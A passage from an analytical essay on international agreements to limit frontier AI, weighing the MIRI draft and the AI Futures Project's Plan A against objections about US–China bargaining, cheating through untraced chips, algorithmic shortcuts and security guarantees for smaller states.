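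The United States and China would start as the only members of the council that governs the agreement, and each could verify compliance for itself. The draft thus offers them security and control over the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead and that the agreement would impose costs on industry. They accept these losses because they think a race is more dangerous. They suggest offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions where those offers are not enough.

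Both proposals have to account for a country that leaves openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Japan gave two years' notice before it left the Washington Naval Treaty, but battleships took longer to build than data centres. Notice gives the remaining countries time to restart their programmes, but it doesn't help against a country that cheats without leaving.

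### The case against an arms control deal

Some critics think a slowdown would mainly help the country that is behind. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Washington is unlikely to accept those terms, but China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspection would not solve this, because the two sides would still disagree about who should benefit.

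Anthropic argues for keeping the American lead. It says that export controls have held China back, and that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, loopholes in the controls and copying from American models. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But if the United States could widen its lead, it would give up more by pausing than Gan's example suggests.

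Part of this objection depends on the terms. A joint pause need not close the gap, and a follower that learns mostly from the leader loses its best source of progress when the leader stops. Sharing research closes the gap, so negotiators could limit the sharing to safety work. China would then get less from the deal, and Friedman's dilemma would return in a milder form. Whether any terms suit both countries depends on how much danger they see in a race. If both see a great deal, each can accept a worse position than it would like and still gain, but if Washington sees little, Friedman is probably right.

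Cheating is the other main worry. The plan's supporters hope that keeping track of chips will make trust unnecessary, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains. But the AI Futures Project expects to trace only 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a secret project that collected all the untraced 1.5 per cent would work about an eighth as fast as one with all the chips.

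That is close to the speed of the follower's own research in Gan's example. The follower still caught up with a paused leader in a year because it could also learn from the leader's work. Passing the leader would be much slower, since the follower would have nothing left to copy. Even a leader that waited out a full three-year pause would still reach the final stage first. Secret research is therefore more dangerous if a brief lead is enough to do serious harm.

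In the scenario, a secret project has a less than 10 per cent chance of victory. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain from cheating even if the project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States. But China would get that benefit just by signing, so a secret project has to bring enough extra advantage to justify the risk that inspectors find it and the race resumes.

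A better objection is that researchers might find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, so that counting chips would no longer be enough. One commenter raised this in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, and another added that if both governments knew the method, each could use it in secret. Plan A includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, and the MIRI draft would restrict some research outright. But inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips, so neither proposal fully answers the objection.

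### Whether a leader could protect smaller states

Smaller states could turn to stronger powers for protection. Japan and South Korea already have American guarantees, which could cover threats from Chinese AI as well as Chinese missiles. An ally that gave up its own frontier AI programme would then lose less security than an unprotected state. It would still lose income, so the guarantor might also have to offer access to models or computing power.

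AI could make such a guarantee more or less believable. In the earlier example, the guarantor G would lose 50 by fighting for its ally B and 55 by abandoning it, so it would fight. If AI weapons reduced its loss from fighting to 20, the guarantee would be much more believable. But AI might also make G less dependent on its allies' bases, factories and goodwill. If G then lost only 15 by abandoning B, it would stay out of the war.

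A guarantee from the United States also would not reassure a country that fears the United States. De Gaulle wanted the bomb so that France would be independent, and France might want its own AI for the same reason. Non-aligned countries such as India may care more about having some say over the rules and a promise that neither of the two leading AI powers will use AI against them. The MIRI draft would let the governing council admit other states with significant power or influence over AI, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can act quickly.

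Countries outside the council would depend on the two leaders to watch each other. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about chips that contain security processors from two rival blocs. Other countries could trust such chips without trusting either bloc, as long as the blocs did not collude against them.
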